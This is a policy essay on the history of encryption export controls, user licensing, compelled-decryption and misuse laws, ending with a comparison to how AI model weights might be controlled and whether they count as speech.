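Export law had long exempted most published information. The arms regulations exempted technical data that people could buy at a newsstand or read in a public library. As Altman and McGlone explain, the Commerce Department's rules also excluded software that anyone could get free or for the cost of copying. When the department took over encryption controls at the end of 1996, it did not extend this exclusion to encryption software. A free encryption program on the internet therefore needed a licence, while a free word processor on the same site did not. Patel relied on this difference in her 1997 ruling.

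Printed source code stayed exempt, and the company Zimmermann founded quoted the regulation in its software licence. The distinction between printed and electronic code was hard to defend once scanners could read the pages. Printing still added weeks of tedious work, which may have been all that officials hoped for.

In January 2000 the government extended similar treatment to source code online. Anyone could publish encryption source code without a licence or prior review if it was publicly available and they charged no fee or royalty for commercial products made with it. They had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it, which let officials learn what was in circulation. Publishers still could not knowingly send the code to the barred countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count. The lawsuits were probably one reason for the change,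 alongside commercial ones.

### Are model weights speech?

In 2024, when the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems, civil liberties groups and academics cited the source code cases to warn that limits on publishing model weights might also violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these critics misread the cases. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people read it to understand one another's ideas. Even an expert cannot interpret weights by looking at them, and their main purpose is to make a computer do something. In his view, weights resemble object code, which the court did not rule on.

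Rozenshtein also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's objection to the Junger ruling. If an object counts as speech because it conveys ideas about itself, then a padlock is speech, since the best way to learn how a lock works is to take it apart. This seems a sound objection to treating everything informative as speech. It is less decisive when researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study a model, which is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. Rozenshtein accepts that weights may be a kind of scientific data, but thinks it matters more that they are used primarily as instructions.

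Printing a model's weights would not help either side much, because 70 billion weights at a thousand per page would fill 70 million pages, compared with 6,000 for PGP.

Supporters of protection mostly base their case on what models produce. Another Lawfare article stresses that language models are trained on speech and argues that rules on them should face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a government to pass. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) attacks a federal judge's remark in a chatbot lawsuit that the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) reports that the judge was "not prepared" to decide the point at that early stage and that the parties settled. It concludes that many chatbot answers deserve protection.

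A right to receive a model's answers would not necessarily include a right to distribute its weights. Rozenshtein acknowledges that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its compiled code is not speech. But a control on publishing weights would change little for most people, who use models through a company's servers.

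*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) bases its argument on the developer's own expression. Anthropic writes a document of values, called a constitution, and trains its Claude models to follow it. Özden connects this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. The argument would help a company resisting a government order to change its model's values more than one seeking to publish its model's weights. It would not obviously cover a model trained only to predict protein shapes.

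No court seems to have ruled on whether weights themselves are speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) approaches the question through the distinction between function and expression that divided the judges in the 1990s. If a court decided that weights are speech, a licensing system for publishing them would probably need the safeguards that the Justice Department described in 1978: precise standards and a prompt hearing before a judge, with the burden on the government. If it decided that they are not, the First Amendment would still apply to restrictions on papers explaining how to train a model.

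## What the controls achieved, why they were relaxed and what remains

The judges in the source code cases had to consider whether the encryption controls were lawful, but not whether they worked. Officials in the 1990s expected strong encryption to become widespread and wanted to delay it, so it is fairer to judge the controls by how long they delayed it and what burdens they imposed. People commonly judge them by the end result instead, and say they failed because almost every phone and browser now contains strong encryption.

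Assessments of whether the controls delayed the spread of cryptography are more favourable. The National Research Council's 1996 report recommended relaxing the controls, yet it found that they had had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide. Vermeer similarly concluded in 2024 that the controls slowed the spread but did not stop motivated users. This is not an independent finding, because it relies on three pages of the council's report. Nobody seems to have measured the delay since 1996, so the claim that the controls caused one still rests mainly on the evidence the council had then.

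### Evidence of a delay

The committee relied on facts about the software market. The controls limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, which was the vendors' main complaint. The United States accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology, so this affected a large part of the market. Foreign companies had not filled the gap. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States.

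General-purpose software matters because most people encrypt only when a program they already use does it for them. A separate encryption program takes effort to find, install and run. Those on the internet came with little support and no established company behind them, and the committee thought large corporate customers were unlikely to rely on them. Good encryption in an ordinary email program was therefore a greater threat to an intelligence agency's bulk collection of traffic than a specialist product that few people used.

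Supporters of the controls also pointed out that few businesses abroad used encryption, and that much of the traffic agencies intercepted was unencrypted. The committee did not accept this as proof, because few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any kind. Foreigners might have ignored it even without controls. The comparison is imperfect, since the controls had also weakened many products sold in the United States. Low use abroad could reflect either effective controls or how few people yet saw a need for encryption.

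The committee expected demand for encryption to rise suddenly at some point, as it had for fax machines, which become more useful as more people own them. If the committee was right, the controls may have had their largest effect by keeping encryption out of products that would have got people used to it. This is hard to test, and market analysts had been wrongly predicting a surge for years.

Any delay the controls caused was uneven. The major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice, and limits on American products could not prevent that. Large corporations and rich governments could also afford to develop their own, while small companies and poorer governments were more likely to buy what was on the market. Some of the poorer governments were hostile to the United States and of great interest to its intelligence agencies, but they were also the least likely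 to respect American copyright. A single disk taken abroad could be copied perfectly any number of times, and customs officers could not tell it from any other disk.

### Surveys of foreign products

The critics' best-known evidence was a survey by Trusted Information Systems, the security company that also proposed its own form of key escrow. By the end of March 1996 the company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. It said that foreign products seemed about as good as American ones and that other countries' export controls appeared less restrictive.

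The survey showed that many products were advertised, but not how well they worked. The company had brochures for the products but physical copies of fewer than 10%. When the council's committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, it found serious weaknesses, even though sales literature presumably shows a product at its best. One British program accepted a key of a single character. Another product's manual suggested that a user called Bill might choose the key "billbum". An Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor.

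American products were not obviously better than foreign ones. The committee cites a reviewer with no training in cryptography who tested eight popular American programs. In under two hours, he opened files that four of them were supposed to protect. The critics were probably right that foreign and American products were comparable in quality, but this was partly because many of both were poor.

The survey and the government's study could both be right because they measured different things. Hundreds of specialist products were on sale around the world, but foreign companies had not yet built encryption into the word processors and email programs that most offices used. This also fits Vermeer's conclusion, since people who badly wanted encryption could find it, but those who did not care would not get it by default.

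Later surveys found more foreign products. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 1997 Trusted Information Systems counted 656 from 29 countries and 963 American ones. In June 1999 a George Washington University study found more than 800 from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. It also found more than 512 companies making or distributing cryptographic products in over 70 countries outside the United States. Officials conceded that strong foreign products existed, but said that few people used them and that some were weaker than advertised. The surveys counted products rather than users, so they could not show whether officials were right about how few people used them.

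American companies helped create some of this foreign supply. The council's committee noted that a company could legally sell the source code of a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which could then add the encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security announced it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything the company could easily export. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss firm to write a version of PGP from the printed book. A Dutch firm then sold it under the PGP name. Network Associates gave the Swiss firm no technical help and believed it had broken no law.

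Such cases support the National Research Council's overall conclusion that export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge.

### Lost sales

Industry groups put the cost of the controls in the billions of dollars. The National Research Council collected the first four estimates in the table, and the Congressional Research Service reported the last.

| Who made or cited the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
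|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Company revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of related computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
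| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Losses across the US economy by 2002 | $35–96 billion |

Only the smallest figure counts losses that had already happened. Revenue "at risk" includes sales that companies might have kept despite the controls. The 1998 forecast assumed that the policy would stay in force until 2002, but the government dropped most of it in 2000, so nobody can check the forecast against what happened.

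The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its estimates ranged from several hundred million dollars a year, for products sold purely for security, to many tens of billions, for all hardware and software that might include encryption. Either figure can be defended. Customers bought Lotus Notes, for example, to share documents and messages within a company, but it would not have sold without encryption. If a foreign bank rejected such a program because its encryption was too weak, the vendor lost the price of the whole program.

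Even a single lost sale was hard to identify. A customer that rejected an American bid with 40-bit encryption might have objected to the price, and did not have to give its reasons. One that expected licensing trouble might never have invited an American bid. The Software Publishers Association gave the committee specific cases, including a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell Data Encryption Standard products to a foreign firm. Security officials thought the industry's figures were considerably overstated. But some companies would talk to the committee only in confidence, because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next licence application.

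The committee concluded that the loss was too small to decide the policy debate but was likely to grow quickly. Companies that have built their operations around one supplier's software seldom switch, so customers that American vendors lost during a few years of restrictions could stay with foreign suppliers for much longer. This shift would also have harmed the government. Foreign suppliers did not have to submit their products for review, so the NSA would have known less about the encryption in use.

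### Why the government relaxed the controls

The White House announced the general relaxation of the controls on 16 September 1999. Vermeer attributes the end of the old regime partly to legislation and First Amendment cases. This overstates the role of both, because Congress never passed an encryption law and no final court ruling struck down the controls. Several pressures probably combined to end the regime, some much more important than others.

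Exporters had no legal right to a licence on the ground that equivalent encryption products were available abroad. The Commerce Department, which took over control of commercial encryption in 1996, was generally required to take equivalent foreign products into account. But President Clinton's order of 15 November 1996 exempted encryption from that rule, on the ground that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. The order also stated that courts could not review the question without exposing classified information. Surveys of foreign products could therefore influence politicians but could not win anyone a licence. The government had known of hundreds of foreign products for years before it relaxed the controls.

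The court cases probably had a narrower effect. The rulings against the government protected only source code, so they put no direct pressure on the controls over finished products. An earlier draft of the new rules lacked the provision that let people publish source code online, and the government added it after industry and privacy groups objected.

In Congress, a House bill to loosen the controls had 257 sponsors, well over half the members, including most leaders of both parties. Its prospects were still uncertain. Five committees had approved five different versions, and the Armed Services and Intelligence versions would have strengthened the president's power to restrict exports. The bill then went to the Rules Committee, which took no action. The change of mood was clearer in the Senate. John McCain, who had sponsored a bill favouring key recovery in 1997, sponsored one in 1999 that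 would have raised the export limit to 64 bits at once and, from 2002, freed products using a planned 128-bit federal standard.

The White House announced its policy less than two months after the House committees finished, and the policy went further than McCain's bill. By changing the regulations itself, the administration satisfied most of the industry and kept the power to tighten the controls again. Privacy groups noticed this and kept asking Congress to write the new policy into law.

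Key recovery could work only if most countries adopted it, and Washington did not get enough support from other governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted guidelines in 1997 that neither endorsed nor rejected police access to keys. In October 1997 the European Commission expressed strong reservations about regulating encryption. Canada, Finland, Germany, France and Taiwan later relaxed or abandoned their own key recovery laws.

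The United States did better on exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which supplier countries agree on common control lists and apply them through their own laws. The arrangement had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 they agreed to a limit of 64 bits for such products and stopped controlling most products of 56 bits or less. But each government still decided how strictly to license exports, and Canada and Britain planned to keep their licensing loose.

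European policy led directly to a further relaxation. In early 2000 American companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The Commerce Department promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage, and in July the administration announced matching terms for exports to the 15 EU members and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

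Electronic commerce and the lobbying that came with it probably mattered most, because they best explain the order in which the controls were relaxed. Banks got strong encryption first, then insurers, hospitals and online shops, and, in 2000, private customers generally. Foreign governments, which had no comparable lobby and were the original targets of the controls, came last. The attacks on 40-bit and 56-bit keys strengthened the commercial argument, since officials could no longer tell businesses that weaker products were good enough.

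### The January 2000 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, put the announcement into law. Companies could send encryption products of any key length to individuals, businesses and other private customers in any country not under embargo. They had to submit each new product for a technical review, and could start exporting 30 days later unless the bureau objected. The rule removed the list of eligible countries and absorbed the separate exemptions for banks, health bodies and online merchants, so merchants no longer had to prove that their encrypted messages concerned a sale.

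Under the rule, the type of customer and the way a product was sold mattered more than the length of its key. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for "retail" products, which any customer could buy. To decide whether a product was retail, officials considered what it did, how many copies the company sold and through what channels, whether the user could modify it, and how much vendor support it needed. A foreign ministry could buy the same office software as anyone else, but selling it a large network router required a licence.

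Under the remaining distinction, an internet provider abroad could use any American encryption product to serve the general public, but needed a licence to use the same product to run a private network for a government agency. The bureau said it might look favourably on licence applications for civil uses.

Licence applications for encryption fell immediately. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records 1,094 in the 2000 financial year, 37% fewer than the year before. The bureau approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, returned 243 without action and refused nine, worth about $3 million.

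In October 2000, after an open competition, the government chose Rijndael, an algorithm designed by two Belgian cryptographers, to replace the Data Encryption Standard.

### The rules today

The bureau, since renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, still controls encryption exports, and most companies rely on licence exception ENC. The bureau's *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as permission to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. The government has repeatedly added to and trimmed this exception since 2000. In 2010 it stopped applying encryption controls to products whose main purpose is something other than computing, communications, networking, data storage or information security. Crowell & Moring's *Welcome Revisions to the Encryption Export Control Regulations*, a law firm's note to clients, also predicted that another change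 that year would cut applications to export encryption technology by about 60%.

Mass-market products have the easiest terms. The Wassenaar Arrangement's cryptography note exempts products from the main controls if anyone can buy them from stock, in person or remotely, and the user cannot easily change the encryption. Hong Kong's control list, as reproduced in the Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security*, includes this note and also exempts products that people carry for their own use. Until February 1996, an American who took an encryption program abroad on a laptop needed a temporary export licence. Officials had promised a simple exemption but took two years to issue it.

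For other products, the exception's conditions depend on the product and the customer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, as updated in February 2025. The table gives the main categories, based on the bureau's *License Exception ENC*. "Listed countries" are a group of mostly allied states where customers can generally receive these products without a waiting period. The last column leaves out embargoed countries, to which the exception never applies.

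| Product | What the exporter must do | Who can receive it without a licence outside the listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary encryption products | Classify the product itself and report it once a year | Any customer |
| Encryption chips and programming libraries | Request a review, usually with a 30-day wait | Any customer |
| High-capacity network equipment | Request a review and report sales twice a year | Private customers and "less sensitive" government bodies |
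| Unpublished source code, quantum cryptography, emergency-service radios and tools for breaking into networks | Request a review and report sales twice a year | Private customers |
| Equipment and software for breaking encryption | Request a review and report sales twice a year | Private customers (governments in listed countries also need a licence) |
| Products with a socket for the user's own encryption | Request a review and report sales twice a year | Nobody |

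Several features of the current rules date from the 1990s. Officials then worried that foreign buyers would plug strong encryption into American products, and products with sockets for it still have some of the strictest terms in the table. Exporters need not report sales to American banks, or to the banks' customers, for banking purposes. Key length is still a minor threshold, since products with secret keys of up to 64 bits are exempt from sales reports. Review requests and reports still go to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

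The category of "less sensitive" government bodies dates from September 2016. Before then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters needed licences for government customers outside the listed countries. They no longer need licences for the less sensitive bodies but must still report the sales. The exception also has a condition that depends directly on use. A company cannot rely on it to export tools for breaking encryption or attacking networks if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them against a computer system without the owner's permission.

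The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have kept similar lists. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists again that year in response to changes in technology and international security.

### Wind River

In the best-known enforcement case, Wind River Systems, a Californian subsidiary of Intel, agreed in October 2014 to pay $750,000 for exporting software with encryption without the licences it needed to supply certain customers. Between 2008 and 2011 it made 55 of these exports of its operating software, worth $2.9 million, to governments and other customers in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Intel Subsidiary Agrees to $750,000 Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports* (2014). Some of the Chinese customers were on the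 Entity List, which names organisations that Americans generally cannot supply without a licence.

The penalty surprised export lawyers. Goodwin's *Software Companies Now on Notice That Encryption Exports May Be Treated More* (2014), a law firm's note, called it a sharp departure from the bureau's past practice. Export Law Blog's *Intel Sub Fined for Encryption Exports* (2014) said it was the first announced fine for encryption exports that its writer knew of, and scoffed at the idea that the rules could still keep much out of foreign hands. If that is right about the fine, the government publicly fined no one under the January 2000 rule for more than 14 years.

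The government learned of the sales because Wind River reported them in April 2012, after they had continued for several years. The company's penalty was considerably reduced because it came forward, and the fine came to about a quarter of the value of the sales. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect has good reason to report such mistakes, but a small dealer who knowingly supplies a foreign army does not, and the case doesn't show how often such dealers make these sales.

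### Measurable results

The Bureau of Export Administration claimed in a 2001 report that the remaining controls could be very effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and the countries with the technology mostly shared American concerns. This argument is plausible for large network equipment, which comes from a few manufacturers and needs installation and support, but weak for software. In the same report, the bureau admitted that officials had difficulty detecting some encryption exports and that open-source encryption was harder to control than proprietary products. One company told the bureau that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because sellers cannot check who the customer is. The bureau did not estimate how many hostile governments or criminals had gone without encryption because of the controls.

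The small number of refusals does not show how much the controls restricted sales either, because companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to block. In the 1990s security officials told the council's committee that they approved nearly all applications, while vendors said they had held back products after officials informally indicated that they would refuse approval. Similar caution may still keep some companies from applying, but it leaves no record.

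In 1996 officials described two aims, delaying strong encryption and monitoring its development, and the current rules mainly serve the second. Between January and September 2000, officials received 680 requests to review products with keys longer than 64 bits, covering 1,077 items. From the reviews, the NSA learns what methods many commercial products use to protect data, either before or soon after they go on sale abroad. Whether this has helped the NSA read anyone's messages is classified.

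## Rules aimed at users and misuse

American export controls fell mainly on companies that sold encryption, but other rules applied to the people who used it. France and a few other countries made people ask permission before they encrypted anything. Elsewhere, governments left encryption legal and punished people who used it to commit crimes, who refused to unlock evidence, or who knowingly supplied criminals. Perault recommends a similar approach for AI.

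### Licences for users in France

Under a French law of December 1990, anyone who used encryption only to confirm who had sent a message or to check that nobody had altered it had to file a declaration first. Any other use, including keeping a message secret, needed prior authorisation, according to the OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998), a survey of member countries' laws. An office under the secretary general for national defence ran the system.

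That office kept its criteria secret. Bortzmeyer (1995) wrote in the *Le Monde* article *Pour la libéralisation du chiffrement en France* that in practice only the armed forces, the police and, to some extent, banks could use encryption. He inferred that applicants had to show that a well-equipped eavesdropper could break their system, which would have ruled out PGP. If he was right, the rule limited the strength of encryption as well as who could use it.

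The table shows how the rules for users changed.

| Rules | Encryption for authentication only | Encryption for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 1990 | Declaration | Authorisation |
| Law of 1996 | Free | Free if an approved third party managed the keys |
| Decrees of March 1999 | Free | Free up to 40 bits, and up to 128 bits for private individuals or if the supplier had declared the product |
| Law of 2004 | Free | Free |

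France's 1996 law made key escrow a condition of using strong encryption freely, whereas the Clinton administration only encouraged it. The French government then had to work out who could hold the keys and how. Praxagora (1998), a technology editor's website, describes a March 1998 order that required guarded zones and identity checks for staff, some of whom also needed security clearance. These measures were expensive, and users who could keep their own keys for free had little reason to pay for them. Even a visiting American salesman needed permission to bring in a laptop with ordinary encryption software.

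Many people ignored the rules. The deputy Patrice Martin-Lalande told the government in November 1998 (*Question écrite n° 21359*) that uncontrolled products, often of doubtful quality, were spreading quickly among the public, and that the simpler procedure for weak encryption was as burdensome as the old licences. Bortzmeyer later recalled that everyone had ignored the ban for years, including government departments, which exchanged PGP messages with outsiders. He still thought the threat of prosecution had discouraged people from using encryption. The rules therefore mostly burdened those who obeyed them, because a drug dealer who already risked prison could download PGP like anyone else.

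On 19 January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin abandoned the policy. He said the 1996 law severely restricted encryption without letting the authorities fight its criminal use effectively, and risked isolating France from its main partners. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by an American campaign group, gives his statement in English. In an interview with Praxagora (1999), Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, attributed the change partly to lobbying by companies and criticism from the European Union, Germany and the Nordic countries. He thought the most important reason might be that France hated to look technologically backward.

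For a while, a business using keys of more than 40 bits still had to check that the maker, supplier or importer had declared the product, as the government explained in its answer to the deputy Olivier de Chazeaux (*Question écrite n° 25103*). Jospin also promised to make it a crime to refuse to give judges the readable version of encrypted documents, and Parliament created that offence in 2001.

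### China's rules on commercial encryption

Most countries in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's survey did not restrict domestic use of encryption. The survey lists ten that did, including Russia, Pakistan, Singapore and Israel, and notes that many did not seem to enforce their rules.

China has kept its controls, although it has changed them a good deal. In October 1999 its State Council issued regulations that treated commercial encryption as a state secret. Only state-designated organisations could make or sell it, and users could not choose foreign products. Foreign companies protested, and in 2000 the authorities explained that the regulations covered only products whose core function was encryption, which excluded ordinary browsers and mobile phones.

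A new Cryptography Law took effect in China in January 2020. It reserves two classes of encryption for state secrets and lets companies and individuals use a third, commercial encryption, to protect other information. Some products that affect national security need an import licence, but mass-market consumer goods do not. Officials supervise commercial encryption through routine checks and random inspections, and operators of critical networks must use it. The system has probably lasted because it now regulates mainly manufacturers and large operators, whom officials can find and inspect. The government can also demand data from the companies that run China's messaging services, so it depends less on controlling what each user installs.

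### Penalties for using encryption in a crime

In 1996 the National Research Council proposed a rule that required no licences. Its Recommendation 5.4 asked Congress to "seriously consider" criminal penalties for using encrypted communications in interstate commerce "with the intent to commit a federal crime". The committee compared this to the mail fraud laws, which add penalties for fraudsters who use the post. It wanted to outlaw this use of encryption but keep all types legal within the United States, because a ban would also affect law-abiding people.

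The committee expected difficulties with penalizing the use of encryption in a crime. A prosecutor who could not prove the main crime might seek a conviction for the encryption instead. The law would have to exclude authentication and foreign languages that few people know. Data compression would be ambiguous because it also hides what a message contains. Legislators would need to define "use" for products that encrypt everything automatically. The committee took no position on whether such penalties work, noting that people disputed the value of similar gun laws.

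Congress considered punishing the criminal use of encryption in an early version of the House bill that later had 257 sponsors. As introduced in 1997, the bill covered anyone who wilfully used encryption to further a crime. The House Judiciary Committee's version of the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) was narrower. It covered anyone who, while committing a federal felony, encrypted incriminating information to hide it from police or prosecutors. The maximum sentence was five years, or ten for a repeat offence.

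The same bill guaranteed Americans the right to use and sell any encryption, and required the attorney general to collect data on cases in which encryption had obstructed federal law enforcement. Such data would have shown how much criminals' use of encryption hindered law enforcement. A 1999 version in the U.S. House of Representatives kept the offence, but neither version became law.

Several states did pass such laws. CYB3RCRIM3's *Unlawful Use of Encryption* (2008), a law blog post, lists Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota, Nevada and Virginia. Most of these laws are much broader than the House committee's version. The Code of Virginia's *Encryption used in criminal activity* makes it a separate misdemeanour to use encryption wilfully to further "any criminal activity". The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Unlawful use of encryption* (2019) also makes it an offence to use encryption, directly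 or indirectly, to delay the administration of the law. Minnesota Statutes' *Criminal Use of Encryption* (2012) sets a maximum of five years in prison. Under Minnesota Statutes (2018), that maximum applies when the underlying crime is a felony or the offender has at least two earlier convictions for this or similar offences; otherwise the limit is one year.

Prosecutions seem to be rare. A thread on the forum of the hacker conference DEF CON, *Using Encryption to conceal a crime*, discusses one, in which Minnesota prosecutors charged a former official of the state's natural resources department over a data breach. Prosecutors who can prove the main crime gain little from an extra misdemeanour. The committee's concern about automatic encryption is also more serious now, because phones encrypt their contents by default and almost any crime planned on one could arguably fall under the broader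 laws.

### Compelled decryption

Because an extra penalty does not help the police read a suspect's files, Britain makes it a crime to withhold the key. Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, in force since October 2007, lets the police serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key to lawfully obtained data. The recipient must produce the readable data or, in special circumstances, the key. The police normally need a judge's permission, the demand must be proportionate, and there must be no other reasonable way to get the data.

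Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Because people may forget a password, a defendant who produces enough evidence to put possession of the key in doubt must be acquitted unless the prosecution proves possession beyond reasonable doubt.

The Chief Surveillance Commissioner, who oversaw these powers, reported that the police served notices on 15 people in the year to March 2009. Eleven did not comply. Prosecutors charged seven of them, and courts had convicted two. The first reported prison sentence, in 2009, was 13 months, and in 2010 a 19-year-old received 16 weeks for withholding a password in a child abuse investigation. These cases are few and early, but they show the weakness of the power, which is that a suspect whose files would prove a crime with a ten-year sentence is better off refusing and serving two years.

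English judges found little conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In 2008 the Court of Appeal compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists independently of the suspect's will. It accepted that a suspect's knowledge of the key might itself be incriminating, and left it to trial judges to exclude evidence of that knowledge if using it would be unfair.

American courts are divided over whether the government can force a suspect to unlock a device. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. It generally does not protect the contents of files that a suspect created voluntarily, but unlocking a device can amount to testimony that the suspect knows the password and controls what is inside. Courts make an exception when the government already knows what the act would reveal, but they disagree about whether it must know only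 that the suspect has the password or also which files are on the device.

In 2012 a federal appeals court in Atlanta refused to let prosecutors compel a man to decrypt his drives, because the prosecutors could not show that they knew of any particular files on the drives. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a decryption order against Francis Rawls, a former police officer, after investigators had gathered evidence of what his drives contained. Rawls said he could not remember the passwords and spent more than four years in jail for contempt of court, until the same court ruled in 2020 that the limit was 18 months. The highest courts of Indiana and Pennsylvania have refused such orders, and New Jersey's has allowed one. The Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey case in 2021.

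### Suppliers who served criminals

Police have also pursued companies that sold encrypted phones to criminals. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, removed the cameras, microphones and location tracking from BlackBerry phones and sold them with encrypted messaging. The company could wipe a phone remotely if the police seized it. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that the company had made the product for drug trafficking. American agents arrested him in March 2018.

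Prosecutors charged Ramos with racketeering conspiracy, so they had to show that he had knowingly joined others in helping traffickers. He pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $80 million, and in May 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Because of the plea, no jury tested the prosecutors' theory. Four associates charged with him were still fugitives when he was sentenced.

Sky Global, another Canadian company, is a harder case. In March 2021, after European police had read large numbers of its customers' messages, American prosecutors charged its chief executive, Jean-François Eap, with the same kind of conspiracy. Eap denied the charge and said that the company stood for privacy and did not condone crime, and four years later no court had tried him.

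It is hard to separate such companies from messaging services that some criminals happen to use. American conspiracy law already makes a similar distinction for other goods. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor huge quantities of morphine, but said that sellers of ordinary goods such as sugar would not usually become conspirators just by knowing of a buyer's illegal plans. Strong encryption is now closer to sugar than to morphine, so evidence of how a company designed and marketed its product, and what its managers told customers, matters a great deal.

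Criminals also replaced the phones they lost when Phantom Secure closed. The FBI recruited a seller of such devices and secretly ran a new service, Anom, which reached about 12,000 phones. In June 2021 police in many countries used Anom's messages to make more than 800 arrests. The operation worked because the customers wanted a specialist criminal product. An ordinary messaging app would have been much harder to replace with a police version.

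Courts can tell good uses from bad ones more easily than export officials could, because they judge what someone has already done. People who commit no crime can keep using strong encryption. But laws that punish misuse do nothing to limit the tool to lawful uses beforehand, and they work only when the police can identify offenders and bring them to court. They would not have helped the NSA read a foreign government's messages, which was the original purpose of the export controls.

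### Duties to encrypt

Some rules oblige organisations to use encryption. *A crypto can of worms* (Jackson, 2008) reports that in October 2008 Nevada became the first state to require businesses to encrypt customers' personal information before sending it electronically outside their own secure systems, except by fax. Jackson expected the law to cause as many problems as it solved. Nevada can require encryption for one purpose and punish its use for another because neither law depends on the strength of the product.

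US federal rules require hospitals and insurers to consider encrypting patients' electronic records and, if they decide against it, to record why and adopt a reasonable alternative. A stronger incentive came in 2009, when Congress required these organisations to tell patients about data breaches unless the lost data was properly encrypted. Since June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission has required mortgage brokers, non-bank lenders and similar firms to encrypt customer information in storage and in transit, unless the firm's security officer approves an equivalent safeguard in writing.

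These duties are easier to apply than the sector exemptions in export law, because the regulator already supervises the firm and does not have to stop it from using the same program for something else. An inspector can also check compliance before anyone is harmed.

Sector duties can conflict with general limits, as they did in India. Internet providers' licences allowed encryption keys of up to 40 bits, and anything stronger required written permission and a copy of the key deposited with the telecommunications department. In 2001 the Reserve Bank of India told banks to protect online banking with at least 128-bit encryption.

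## How AI resembles encryption as a thing to control, and how it differs

The encryption controls ran into trouble partly because one programmer could write a good program, anyone could copy it and run it on an ordinary computer, and an outsider who intercepted a message could not tell its purpose. A lesson from the 1990s applies to AI only where AI shares the feature behind that lesson, which often depends on whether a developer publishes a model's weights or keeps them on its own servers.

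| | Encryption software in the 1990s | AI model with published weights | AI model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Free and perfect | Free and perfect | Customers never hold a copy |
| Cost of making a good one | One programmer's time, for the first PGP | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Equipment the user needs | A home computer | Specialised chips for the largest models | Any device with an internet connection |
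| Who can watch the use | Nobody | Nobody, if the user runs it privately | The developer |
| Main security worry | Unreadable messages | Direct help with attacks | Direct help with attacks |

### Copying, cost and chips

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. It later published the weights, TechInformed reports, so that others could run the model on their own machines. These files copy as perfectly as PGP did. The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model for good, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

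Running a copy of a large open model is harder than running PGP was. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so a private user has to own or rent a bank of specialised chips. A company that rents out chips can at least ask who the customer is. Some smaller open models, however, run on a laptop.

A model that stays on its developer's servers does not spread this way unless someone steals the weights. Rivals can still collect its answers in bulk and train their own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an allegation that Moonshot distilled models made by the American company Anthropic. Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at hacking, since an imitator learns only the abilities that appear in the answers.

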